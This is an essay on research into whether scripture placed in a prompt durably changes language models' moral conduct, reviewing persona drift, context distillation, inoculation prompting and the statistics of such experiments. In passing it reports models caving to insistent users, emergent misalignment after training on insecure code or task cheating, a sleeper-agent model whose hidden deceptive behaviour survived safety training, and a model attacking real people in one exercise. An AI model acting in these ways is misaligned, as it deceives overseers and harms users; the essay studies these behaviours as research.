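Most research on the morality of models resembles the questions put to Mythos 5 rather than the task it was given. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored models on their moral verdicts, 96 per cent used fixed sets of cases, and three-quarters compared the verdicts with a supposedly correct answer. Reasonable people often disagree about such cases. The training text of newer models may also include the published cases.

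Nearly all the papers also gave models scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one made the model find those facts in a stream of raw information. This may explain much of the gap between models' verdicts and their conduct. In the replayed attack, nobody asked the models whether they were about to hurt someone. Depending on the model, between 43 and 89 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained no explicit reasoning about real harm. VirtueBench describes the temptation and then asks for a choice, so a psalm that raises scores on it may not help a model that fails to notice a moral question.

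There are still good reasons to keep such tests. Many people use models as advisers, and when a model gives advice, its answer is its conduct. If a psalm makes a model give better advice about a dying parent, the user benefits whether or not the model would resist temptation itself. Snoswell and colleagues add that developers can't foresee every moral conflict an autonomous model will face, so it must be able to judge some of them for itself. Good judgement doesn't guarantee good conduct, but a model that can't recognise a wrong is unlikely to avoid it except by luck.

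They think models understand morality much better than they behave. Their most interesting argument is that developers can use this gap, because checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. A model that reliably recognises wrongdoing can score another model's conduct during training. On this view, a test of moral understanding is useful even if it doesn't predict behaviour, because it identifies which models can act as judges.

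The o3 experiment suggests that a model trained against a moral judge may learn what the judge rewards without acquiring the values behind it. Its scores would rise either way, so developers who train on a moral benchmark need a different one to find out whether the training worked.

Low scores may be more informative than high ones. A model can choose the virtuous option because it recognises the test or tends to give answers that please the user, but neither explains why it would accept a bribe that is plainly labelled as one. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators studying conduct treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Low scores still need checking for refusals and misunderstandings. For example, GPT-4o scored 14 per cent on the trolley problem mostly because it gave answers that were neither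 yes nor no.

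## How long does a change last, and can training make it permanent?

Even a genuine change in a model's conduct is of little use if it disappears as soon as the user objects or the conversation moves on. Researchers have tested how well the effects of prompts persist, though mostly with personas and instructions rather than scripture. They have also found ways to train a prompt's effect into a model's weights.

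### When the user objects

For each FaithfulBench conversation, Kadous and colleagues subtract the score for the first answer from the score for the answer after the user's objection. A negative difference means the objection moved the advice away from the user's religion.

| Model | Faith unstated | One line | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Inkling | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
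| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.13 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

The one line naming the user's faith roughly doubled the share of correct first answers. Every model lost more with the line than without it, but there were also more correct answers to lose. When the first answer was correct, models partly gave way in 17 per cent of conversations with the line and 21 per cent without it.

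Kadous and colleagues conclude that one line is enough to get a good first answer but not to maintain it after the objection. Their averages suggest that most of the gain lasts, since the line raised scores by 0.40 before the objection and by 0.34, or about 85 per cent as much, after it. The guide's advantage over no information grew from 0.51 to 0.61, because scores fell less with the guide than without it.

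These averages don't show that some scores reversed completely. Terra's, for example, fell from +1 to −1 in the conversation about the dying father. In its second answer, Terra went through a secular checklist about the father's capacity and possible coercion, then concluded that his own choice of an assisted death would carry great weight.

Whether Terra did anything wrong is debatable. The user had withdrawn the premise of the first answer, and a model that refused to discuss the question in secular terms would override the person it was advising. A church might want its own assistant to do that, but a company serving the general public probably wouldn't.

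A better test of firmness is the objection that Kadous and colleagues call insistence, in which the user complains of being judged and says that everyone thinks the plan is fine. This adds almost no information, yet it lowered scores more than any of the other five kinds of objection, by an average of 0.36 across the five models. Requests to leave religion out lowered them by 0.28. The average hardly moved when the user misquoted a religious teaching or invented a ruling. This pattern suggests that the models gave in to please the user rather than because an argument had persuaded them.

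The guide helped most where the line was weak, which was when the user asked to leave religion out. Kadous and colleagues matched these conversations by scenario and model. In 424 pairs, the model agreed to this with the line but not with the guide, while the reverse happened in only 54. In the transcripts, models with the line tended to keep the practical advice and drop the religious requirement, whereas models with the guide kept both.

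### Does a prompt fade as the conversation grows?

FaithfulBench repeated the line or guide in every message, so it tested pressure and not fading. Its companion experiment, FaithfulWeights, tested fading by adding filler. With 12,000 tokens of filler (roughly 9,000 words), the guide had less effect, and the loss was largest on Catholic and Sunni dilemmas, where good advice often means stating a binding rule. A model trained on guided answers, which no longer needed the guide, scored higher than the guided model at every amount of filler and declined about half as fast.

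The trained model's decline is odd, because it had no guide for the filler to move further away. The filler must have disturbed its answers in some other way. If it disturbed the prompted model equally, only about half of that model's decline came from the growing distance to the guide. A test of a psalm's effect at a distance therefore needs a control with the same filler and no psalm.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models personas, such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds, testing the models at ten points. The models gradually fell out of character, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved from the character's towards those the same model gave without a persona. The personas faded more when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked the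 characters about themselves. Every conversation fitted well within the model's maximum context, so the model could still read the persona description.

Fading can also make a model safer. The models with personas were at first more likely than the ordinary models to comply with harmful requests, but they became safer as the conversation went on. Fading returns a model to its trained behaviour, so a long conversation would weaken the effect of a prompt whether it encouraged good or bad behaviour.

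*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt closer to a moral prime. In the first message only, the researchers gave a model a value profile that either strongly endorsed or strongly rejected benevolence, meaning concern for people close to oneself. They then asked 100 questions from a values questionnaire in random order, and repeated the whole conversation 50 times for each condition. In both models they tested, the benevolence expressed in the answers drifted towards neutral, slightly faster after the negative profile. This is only indirect evidence about priming moral behaviour, because the profiles are personas and the researchers scored statements. Still, if the effect of an explicit statement of values fades over 100 turns, there is little reason to expect the effect of a religious prime, such as a psalm, to last longer.

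One explanation is attention decay, in which a system prompt loses influence as the rest of the context grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment whose researchers suggested this after finding significant drift within eight rounds. A 200-token psalm makes up a fifth of a 1,000-token context but only 1 per cent of a 20,000-token one. Models do not weigh all tokens equally, so its effect need not shrink in proportion. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift tends to level off and that reminders reduce it.

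Length alone can't explain everything, though. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of people working with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied each session at several points, so that they could question the copy without affecting the original, and asked something unrelated, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a new chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python.

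The researchers tested 23 models on one of these sessions and compared each with the same model after meaningless filler of equal length. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session, on a four-level scale of how closely they kept to the usual assistant's manner. The change often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. One short exchange reminding the model of its role usually restored the original manner, but control exchanges suggested that the content of the reminder might not matter much. The study measured manner rather than moral behaviour, and a model could start admitting to a favourite language without becoming less honest.

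The subject of the conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models' internal activity stayed close to its usual pattern in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further away in philosophical discussions about AI and in conversations resembling therapy. All these conversations lasted at most 15 turns, so the coding result doesn't contradict the drift that Ding and colleagues found in much longer coding sessions. People who bring scripture to a chatbot may well be grieving or feeling guilty, and such conversations are more like therapy than coding.

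An effect can also grow as context accumulates. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 80,000 words of political writing and compared their positions on issues such as gun control and abortion before and after. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its stated positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position, and these choices shifted by 23.3 per cent for Grok 4 and 10.1 per cent for GPT-5. Longer extracts of conservative writing generally produced larger shifts.

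A political book is a fair analogue of scripture because it is long and doesn't tell the model how to do the task that follows. But these books contained arguments about the topics in the questions, which most psalms don't. A model may also change some answers because it is asked again, so a neutral book of the same length would be a useful control. The tests came straight after the reading, so they show that a long text can change a model's answers but don't measure how long the change lasts.

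In Geng and colleagues' experiments, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another about moral dilemmas and safety questions. The second model's stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, but its choices of action kept changing as the conversation continued. A short test could therefore miss part of an effect on behaviour, which is a reason to measure it late in a conversation as well as early.

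### Moving a prompt into the weights

A prompt alone leaves no trace in a new conversation, but some software carries over messages from an old one. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that resume an earlier session without its system prompt. The persona remains visible in the old messages but no longer has the system prompt's privileged position, and whether the model keeps to it then depends more on what happens next. A resumed session would be a poor test of whether a psalm's effect lasts, even if the software removed the psalm, because the model could imitate the generous answers it had given earlier.

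Context distillation puts a prompt's effect into the weights in three steps. The researcher first gives the model the prompt and collects its answers to many questions, then removes the prompt from the records, and finally trains a copy of the model to give the same answers to the questions alone. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the objective, in slightly different notation, as minimising

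L = average over questions x of D_KL( P(y | t, x; W) ‖ P(y | x; W′) )

Here t is the prompt, y is an answer, W is the original weights and W′ is the copy's weights. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose a model in the ten-coin task either keeps everything or leaves half, and that it leaves half 60 per cent of the time after a psalm and 20 per cent of the time without one. Before training, the divergence is

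0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) ≈ 0.38

If training raises the copy's unprompted rate to 50 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.02. At 60 per cent it reaches zero, and the copy behaves without the psalm as the original did with the psalm.

If the psalm never changed the model's answers, the two sets of probabilities in the formula are the same from the start, and distillation has no effect. Distillation also copies generous answers regardless of what produced them, so if the psalm worked only because the model inferred that the tester wanted generosity, the lasting change may not be the one the researcher hoped for.

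A newer version trains the copy on its own answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the copy answers without the prompt, and the original model, which has the prompt, supplies the probabilities for comparison. The objective reverses the order of the two distributions:

D_KL( P(y | x; W′) ‖ P(y | t, x; W) )

This training penalises the copy for answers that the prompted model would be unlikely to give. It therefore corrects mistakes the copy actually makes, which may not appear in a collection of the original model's answers.

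FaithfulWeights applied distillation to religious guidance. The researchers trained Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, only on guided answers that a judge had approved. They then added preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. To check whether the model had merely memorised the dilemmas, they repeated the process with half of the scenarios held out. When the user's faith was not stated, scores on the held-out half rose by 0.78 after distillation and by 0.90 after preference tuning, with a clear gain in every tradition.

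This is strong evidence that training can carry religious guidance into new conversations about new dilemmas. But the training half included every tradition, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on seven traditions would do better on the eighth.

A second benchmark, AllFaith, partly checks these scores. When its questions gave no information about the user's religion, the share of Gemma's answers with meaningful religious content rose from 1 per cent to 27 per cent after distillation and to 30 per cent after preference tuning. The model's general knowledge appeared intact. But a change in the weights applies to everyone who uses the model, and an atheist may not want religion in nearly a third of the answers. A company can leave out a prompt for such users far more easily than undo the training.

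*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the original prompt back after distillation often made models perform worse, even on problems they had already solved without it. Adding a training term that kept answers with the prompt close to answers without it reduced this harm in 12 of 14 setups. A model trained to reproduce the effects of a psalm might therefore respond badly when a user pastes in the same psalm, but these experiments used other tasks and don't establish that it would.

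### Can good conduct spread as bad conduct does?

Distillation trains a model to behave as its trainers want, but training can also change behaviour they did not target. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also became more likely to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example by expressing hostility to humanity. They called this emergent misalignment.

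In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code and with examples of cheating on tasks. They also found it after training on eccentric but otherwise harmless answers to questions about art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers expressing popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the odd answers imply some malign intent, so training on them shifts the model away from its usual helpful character. This explanation resembles the ideomotor account of priming, in which a word activates whatever a person associates with it, except that here training changes the model's weights.

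If one bad habit can bring others with it, perhaps training on generosity could make a model more honest as well. The title of a paper by Kolář (2026), *Emergent Alignment*, seems to promise this, but the experiment tested something else. Kolář trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to hack code while adding a check on its ethics. A frozen copy of the model classified each answer as ethical, neutral or unethical. Each unethical answer then became a negative example, paired with a better alternative, in a combined objective:

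L = L(code task) + 0.1 × L(preference for the ethical answer)

On unrelated questions, the model with the check scored 91 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 85 for a model trained on the code task alone. Both models learned to hack code equally well, so the check stopped bad conduct from spreading. But the experiment did not show good conduct spreading from narrow training, because the check directly specified which answers were ethical.

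Kolář tried four standards for the ethical check: Asimov's three laws of robotics, the same laws plus a duty to humanity, the question "What would Jesus do?" and the legal standard of a reasonable person. In the Christian version, answers were checked for compassion, forgiveness and humility, and replacements were meant to show that spirit without mentioning Jesus or the Bible. The four standards worked about equally well. Kolář tested only one small model, so one standard may still have a modest advantage, but the result resembles the 2007 dictator game, in which secular words had about the same effect as religious ones.

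In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training in one value affects others. From existing collections of paired answers, they selected pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value, such as honesty, and trained models to prefer that answer. They did this for 15 values and eight models, and compared the training with a system prompt that asked for the value. The table gives the average percentage of answers that expressed the chosen value. Unlike base models, instruct models have already been trained as assistants.

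| Model | Unchanged | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| OLMo-2, instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral, instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

For the instruct models, the prompt had a large effect and training alone had hardly any. Only the effect of training would carry over into a new conversation, so almost all of the improvement would disappear without the prompt. The training was fairly light, and the FaithfulWeights results suggest that other methods can do better, but training something into the weights doesn't guarantee that it will affect the model's behaviour.

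Models steered towards one value also expressed related ones. Steering towards honesty brought out respect and transparency, and steering towards justice brought out fairness. Models refused harmful requests more often when steered towards empathy, honesty or respect for the law, and less often when steered towards deception or violence. Steering towards creativity reduced refusals more than steering towards deception or violence did, which few people would have predicted from the value's name.

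All 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and validating. Arora and colleagues describe this as making them more sycophantic, or more willing to tell users what they want to hear. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test whether models that use more reassuring language also abandon correct answers. They cite more direct evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to be warmer and found both more sycophancy and more factual errors. Arora and colleagues also measured these side effects with training and prompt combined, so the prompt may have caused much of the change. If compassion does make models more eager to please, it could improve a first answer but make the model more likely to give in to an insistent user, the kind of pressure that did the most damage in FaithfulBench.

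### Why leaving the psalm in could spoil the lesson

Context distillation removes the prompt before training. Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that leaving it in as a safeguard, so that the model learns the good answers together with their source, could have almost the opposite of the intended effect.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and then tested the model without that instruction, it still often used capitals but almost always answered in English. They call this inoculation prompting, because a prompt that brings out a trait during training makes the model less likely to show it later.

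Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Ordinary training on example answers minimises

−ln P(answer | context; W)

so an answer that the context already makes likely leaves little to correct. Suppose a model gives a generous answer with probability 0.9 after a psalm and 0.2 without it. With the psalm in the training example the loss is about 0.11, but without it the loss is about 1.61, which pushes much harder for a change in the weights. A trainer who leaves the psalm in may produce a model that is generous after psalms and no different otherwise.

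Inoculation also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added a sentence describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant to three training datasets that can cause it. The models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere once the sentence was removed. The protection depended on the prompt's meaning. A similar sentence that mentioned writing code, but not the errors in it, gave none.

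The prompt can also be a name that the model associates with a behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob spoke Spanish and one called Alice used capitals. They then told it "You are Bob" while training it on capitalised Spanish. The name alone reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. An association can therefore inoculate a model, at least sometimes, and the link between psalms and generosity might do the same. None of these studies tested scripture, so this is an extrapolation from languages, capital letters and computer code.

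According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly also tend to inoculate better against it. If that holds for virtues, the psalms with the largest immediate effect would be the worst to leave in the training data.

The inoculated trait doesn't vanish, either. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other prompts, including some that never appeared in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts were most likely to revive a trait when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models, but it means a model that seems generous only after a particular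 psalm might also become generous after a text that looks quite different to a human reader.

### Does the change survive more training?

Later training can erase an earlier change. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) found that distilling a second set of instructions into a model could overwrite what it had learned from the first. Kolář took models at different stages of emergent misalignment and trained them further with the ethical check, and all of them returned to aligned behaviour. That result is encouraging for correcting misaligned behaviour, but it gives no reason to think aligned behaviour is harder to remove.

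Some dispositions are harder to change. When Arora and colleagues tried to make instruct models more deceptive, using both training and a prompt, transparency and accountability were still the values that appeared most often in the models' answers. The effects of earlier safety training had largely persisted, although the models refused harmful requests less often. That safety training had presumably involved far more data than the 1,780 pairs of answers used to train deception, so the comparison doesn't show that virtues are naturally more durable than vices.

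FaithfulWeights doesn't settle whether training can make the effects of religious guidance permanent. Its gains grew during the second stage of training, but that stage pursued the same goal as the first. It is much easier for a model to keep a behaviour while training still reinforces it than through thousands of examples of something else.

A change in behaviour may last longest when later training never elicits it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively only after a particular trigger, and reported in 2024 that this behaviour persisted through safety training. Kolář's ethical check also failed to detect a model of this kind while the behaviour was dormant, because the model's ordinary answers contained nothing to correct. Once the trigger had brought the behaviour out, the same method removed it. Generosity that appears only after a psalm might survive further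 training in the same way if the training data contained no psalms.

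## What experiment would show that a prime durably changes a model's ethics?

No researcher seems to have put scripture in a model's context, recorded its behaviour in a task with consequences, and applied all four tests of durability to the result. A single study could do this. Most of the work would go into choosing texts and writing scenarios, since running a model takes little effort.

### A prediction that could fail

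The researchers first register a prediction, for example that a model will act rightly more often after religious texts than after secular moral texts. They also state the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 percentage points. They compare religious texts with secular ones because any solemn passage might produce a gain over no text.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for the rest of the plan. Researchers specify in advance each model's exact version, the full wording of every prompt, the settings and how they will treat refusals. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study. Without that disclosure, a team could run the whole experiment privately and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro accepts that a team could still lie, but making a false statement in a public record is riskier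 than leaving the information out.

### Choosing the texts

The study needs at least twenty texts of each kind: religious, secular moral and neutral. The researchers draw the religious texts at random from a list fixed in advance, so that they can't favour the psalms that sound most helpful. The list might include every psalm, every short chapter of the Qur'an and every chapter of the Dhammapada, a collection of the Buddha's sayings. Kadous and Olsen similarly started from a fixed source when they wrote their dilemmas, the 372 chapters of a thirteenth-century compilation of Islamic teaching.

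Each religious text then gets a secular and a neutral partner of about the same length, age and tone. Psalm 23 might go with a passage by Seneca on facing death calmly and an old description of a valley. Readers who don't know the purpose of the study rate how solemn the texts are and remove any that tell the model how to act in one of the tasks. Fame is harder to match, because Psalm 23 must appear in training data far more often than almost any description of a valley. Some famous secular passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, would help.

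Every text appears in the same place, under the same heading ("Today's reading"), so the heading can't explain a difference between conditions.

### A task in which the model acts

Suppose the model works as an agent for a company that maintains bridges. The user asks it to compile the month's inspection records and release the contractor's payment by five o'clock. In one file, every reading matches last year's exactly. The model can release the payment, write to the inspector or alert the safety office, but raising the problem means missing the deadline. Nobody mentions honesty, so the model has to notice the moral question itself.

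Each scenario also needs an innocent version, such as one where a note in the file explains that a sensor had failed and the safety office had agreed to carry over the old readings. Suppose that the model reports 40 per cent of the faked inspections and 10 per cent of the innocent ones after neutral texts, and 60 and 30 per cent after psalms. The gap is 30 points in both cases, so the psalms have made the model more likely to report both kinds of inspection but no better at telling fraud from an honest record.

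The simulation's log records many outcomes, such as whether the payment went out, so these need no grader. Graders judge the others, such as whether an email really challenged the inspector, by reading the transcript without the opening text or any quotation from it. They also guess which kind of text the model had read, and if they do better than chance, the blinding has failed. Doyen and colleagues' walking experiment showed how much an experimenter's expectations can affect results.

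The simulation should have no internet connection. ExecutiveGov reports that draft US guidance on evaluations treats internet access as an especially consequential choice, because models may search for the answers. In the UK AISI exercise, internet access also allowed a model to attack real people.

The researchers run the study on models from several developers and report each model's results separately. Five or six model families are too few to represent all models. They also share much of their training text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated people.

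### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand participants

A researcher who gives one model the same psalm a thousand times has a sample of one psalm and one model, and learns almost nothing about the effect of other psalms.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". As *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains, it means treating the particular words or sentences in an experiment as fixed when they are a sample from the language. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that ignored the variation between items, or between people, produced at least ten times as many false positives as they should have.

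Tal Yarkoni argued in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists treat people as a sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or laboratories. Jahn, in *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited*, describes one of Yarkoni's examples, a replication in which people who had described a criminal they had seen on camera were worse at recognising him later. The result was statistically significant, but Yarkoni didn't think it established a general effect, because the stimuli and the testing site should count as samples too.

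This criticism applies to both sides of the religious priming debate. The 2007 experiments used five religious words, and Billingsley and colleagues reused the same sentences with 1,909 people. Their results are strong evidence about those sentences and weaker evidence about religious words in general.

For the proposed study, suppose there are T texts in each condition, S scenarios, and R runs of every text with every scenario. The variance of the estimated difference between two conditions is approximately

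2τ²/T + ω²/S + 2σ²/(TSR)

Here τ² is the variance between texts of the same kind, ω² is the variance of the effect between scenarios, and σ² is the noise between runs of the same text and scenario. Each condition has its own texts and runs, so τ² and σ² are doubled. Both conditions use the same scenarios, so differences in scenario difficulty cancel and only differences in the effect remain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing questions in this way when comparing models.

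Suppose τ is 0.10, so texts of the same kind typically differ from their average by about 10 percentage points in how often the model acts rightly. With one text per condition, the first term is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, and the standard error is at least √0.02, or about 0.14. More runs can't reduce this minimum because R doesn't appear in the first term. With twenty texts per condition, the minimum falls to √(0.02/20), or about 0.03.

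The table adds assumed values of 0.20 for ω and 0.40 for σ.

| Texts per condition | Scenarios | Runs of each pairing | Total runs, two conditions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.144 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.043 |
| 60 | 100 | 1 | 12,000 | 0.028 |

The design with 2,000 runs is about three times as precise as the single-text design with 100,000.

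Ignoring the variation between texts can make a difference between two particular texts look like an effect of the prime. Suppose a researcher compares one psalm with one neutral text, using a thousand runs of each, and counts every run as a participant. The calculated standard error is 0.018, so any difference above about 3.5 percentage points looks significant. Even if psalms in general have no effect, two texts will differ by more than that about four times in five, and half of those differences will favour the psalm.

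The formula leaves out interactions between text and scenario. A psalm about courage might help in the bridge scenario but not in one about greed, which adds a term that shrinks as T × S grows. One run of each pairing is enough for a precise average, but separating this interaction from random variation between runs takes at least two. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one output per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

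Some scenarios may also be versions of the same story. Ten versions of the bridge story provide less information than ten unrelated stories. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage, the standard error on one reading test tripled.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The report demonstrates mixed models, a form of regression that can treat questions as a random sample. A study of primes would need to treat its priming texts as a random sample too.

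*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that models often vary less than people do, which can make standardised effects look artificially large. Suppose a model leaves an average of four $1 coins, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an average of 4.4 after reading a psalm. Cohen's d would be 2, almost twice the 1.07 in the first 2007 experiment, but the gift would have risen by only 40 cents, compared with $2.38 in that experiment. Researchers should therefore report the change in coins or percentage points.

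### Reporting the best psalm

Trying another prompt takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try many and report the best. Suppose religious texts have no effect on average, but the effects of individual texts are normally distributed with the same τ of 0.10. The best of twenty psalms will then appear to raise good conduct by about 19 points, and the best of all 150 by about 26.

This error is harder to catch than the same error in studies of people. A lucky result with one group of people usually shrinks when somebody tests another group, but anyone who gives the same model the best-performing psalm and the same scenarios will find much the same gain. The gain may be real for that psalm, but crediting it to scripture in general is a mistake that only a test with other texts would expose. Publishing the code doesn't help much because, as Vaccaro notes, it makes the reported version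 reproducible without revealing earlier versions.

Vaccaro shows how far such choices can move a result, using the example of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Varying the model, system prompt, question and other reasonable choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Selective reporting could therefore support any of these conclusions, but the study doesn't measure how often it happens.

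Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, come closer to measuring that. They tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, on 11 tasks with about 40 sensible prompts each. For most of the models, published scores tended to be higher than the median prompt's score. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would an honest effort to find a good prompt, and some published scores were unusually low. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that the best prompt beat the average one by 5 percentage points or more on some text-labelling tasks.

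*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) cites a warning that failing to report unsuccessful prompts is a serious oversight for replication. Current reporting standards don't fully address this. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues asked up to 80 experts to vote on what studies should disclose. The resulting 14 items include the exact prompts and the number of runs, but none is devoted to prompts researchers tried and abandoned. Comparison with other models is optional because it didn't get the required two-thirds of the votes.

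Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their plan, wait for the next suitable model to come out, and run the study on that. Researchers then can't have tuned a prompt to the model, because it didn't exist when they registered the plan. The average wait in the period the paper examines would have been 14.5 days.

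The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where the true answer was known. In one, models had to identify AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, which the researchers presumed was entirely human-written. In 17 of 23 cases, a set-up that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. The same happened in 32 of 44 cases in the other task, which compared the calories in two days' meals, and in six of seven in the researchers' own preregistered test.

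The calorie result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the false effects were probably chance. The true rate was 50 per cent, and Thomas and colleagues counted anything from 53 per cent upwards as a false effect, although each test had only about 100 items. About 24 per cent of all usable results reached 53 per cent, as did 27 per cent of those that followed a false effect. Testing new items on the same model might therefore have removed the false effects too. The safeguard is still worth using in the psalm study, but it can't replace a large sample of texts, because a psalm that happens to suit one model may also suit the next, since both have learned from similar writing.

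Registration is worthwhile even for cheap experiments, because their low cost makes it easy to search for a favourable result, and rerunning the chosen prompt won't reveal the search. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, disagree, seeing little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro wants journals to encourage registration, perhaps through Registered Reports, in which they review a study's plan before its results exist.

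In 2015, critics of religious priming asked for replications by many laboratories. Extra laboratories add people to a human experiment, but in a model experiment they may all query the same weights. They would add more if each selected its own texts and wrote its own scenarios. A NIST programme offers another kind of independence by testing models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

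### What would count as finding no effect?

A result that isn't significant may mean that the prime did nothing or that the study was too small. An equivalence test separates these possibilities. The researchers choose a bound, Δ, before the study, and conclude that any effect is smaller than Δ only if

estimate − 1.645 × SE > −Δ and estimate + 1.645 × SE < Δ

To rule out an effect of Δ points, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval has to fall between −Δ and Δ. Suppose the study with 60 texts per condition finds a difference of 1 point. The interval runs from about −3.6 to 5.6 points, so the researchers can rule out an effect of 10 points but not one of 5. With one text per condition, the interval extends at least 23 points either side of the estimate, so no result could rule out an effect of 10 points.

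Researchers should base the bound on what would matter in practice, then make the study large enough to test it. Repeating each question helps only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models if each answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. On the same assumptions, unlimited answers would lower this only to about 6.6 points.

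To test a bound of 5 points, the psalm study would need about 200 texts per condition and 300 scenarios, but it wouldn't have to try every pairing. If each text and each scenario appeared equally often, 10,000 runs per condition would give a standard error of about 1.6 points, and more than an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence if the true difference were zero.

### Following the effect

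The same comparison between religious, secular and neutral texts continues through each test of durability.

| Test | What the researchers do | What would show that the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Put up to 12,000 tokens of ordinary work records between the text and the decision | The model still acts better after religious texts than after the others |
| Pushback | Have the user object when the model hesitates or raises the problem | The difference remains in the model's final actions |
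| New conversation | Train copies through context distillation, then test them without the texts | Copies trained on answers given after religious texts act better than the other copies |
| Retraining | Train every copy further on unrelated material, such as computer code | The difference between the copies remains |

The researchers could adapt their pushback from the six kinds of objection that Kadous and colleagues wrote for each dilemma. Besides those already described, these include flattery, a good cause offered as an excuse, and the appeal "if you cared about me you'd help". In the bridge scenario, the user might say that the contractor's staff need their wages before a holiday. Kadous and colleagues measure firmness by the change in score after the objection, which could mislead here because a model that never raised the problem has nothing to retract. Comparing final actions across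 all runs avoids this.

In the new-conversation test, each trained copy counts as one observation, however many answers it gives, because the same random variation in training affects all its answers. Training one copy for each of twenty texts in three conditions means 60 copies, which is feasible with small open-weight models. But even if training added no variation of its own, this test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. The researchers should also test the copies on scenarios left out of the training.

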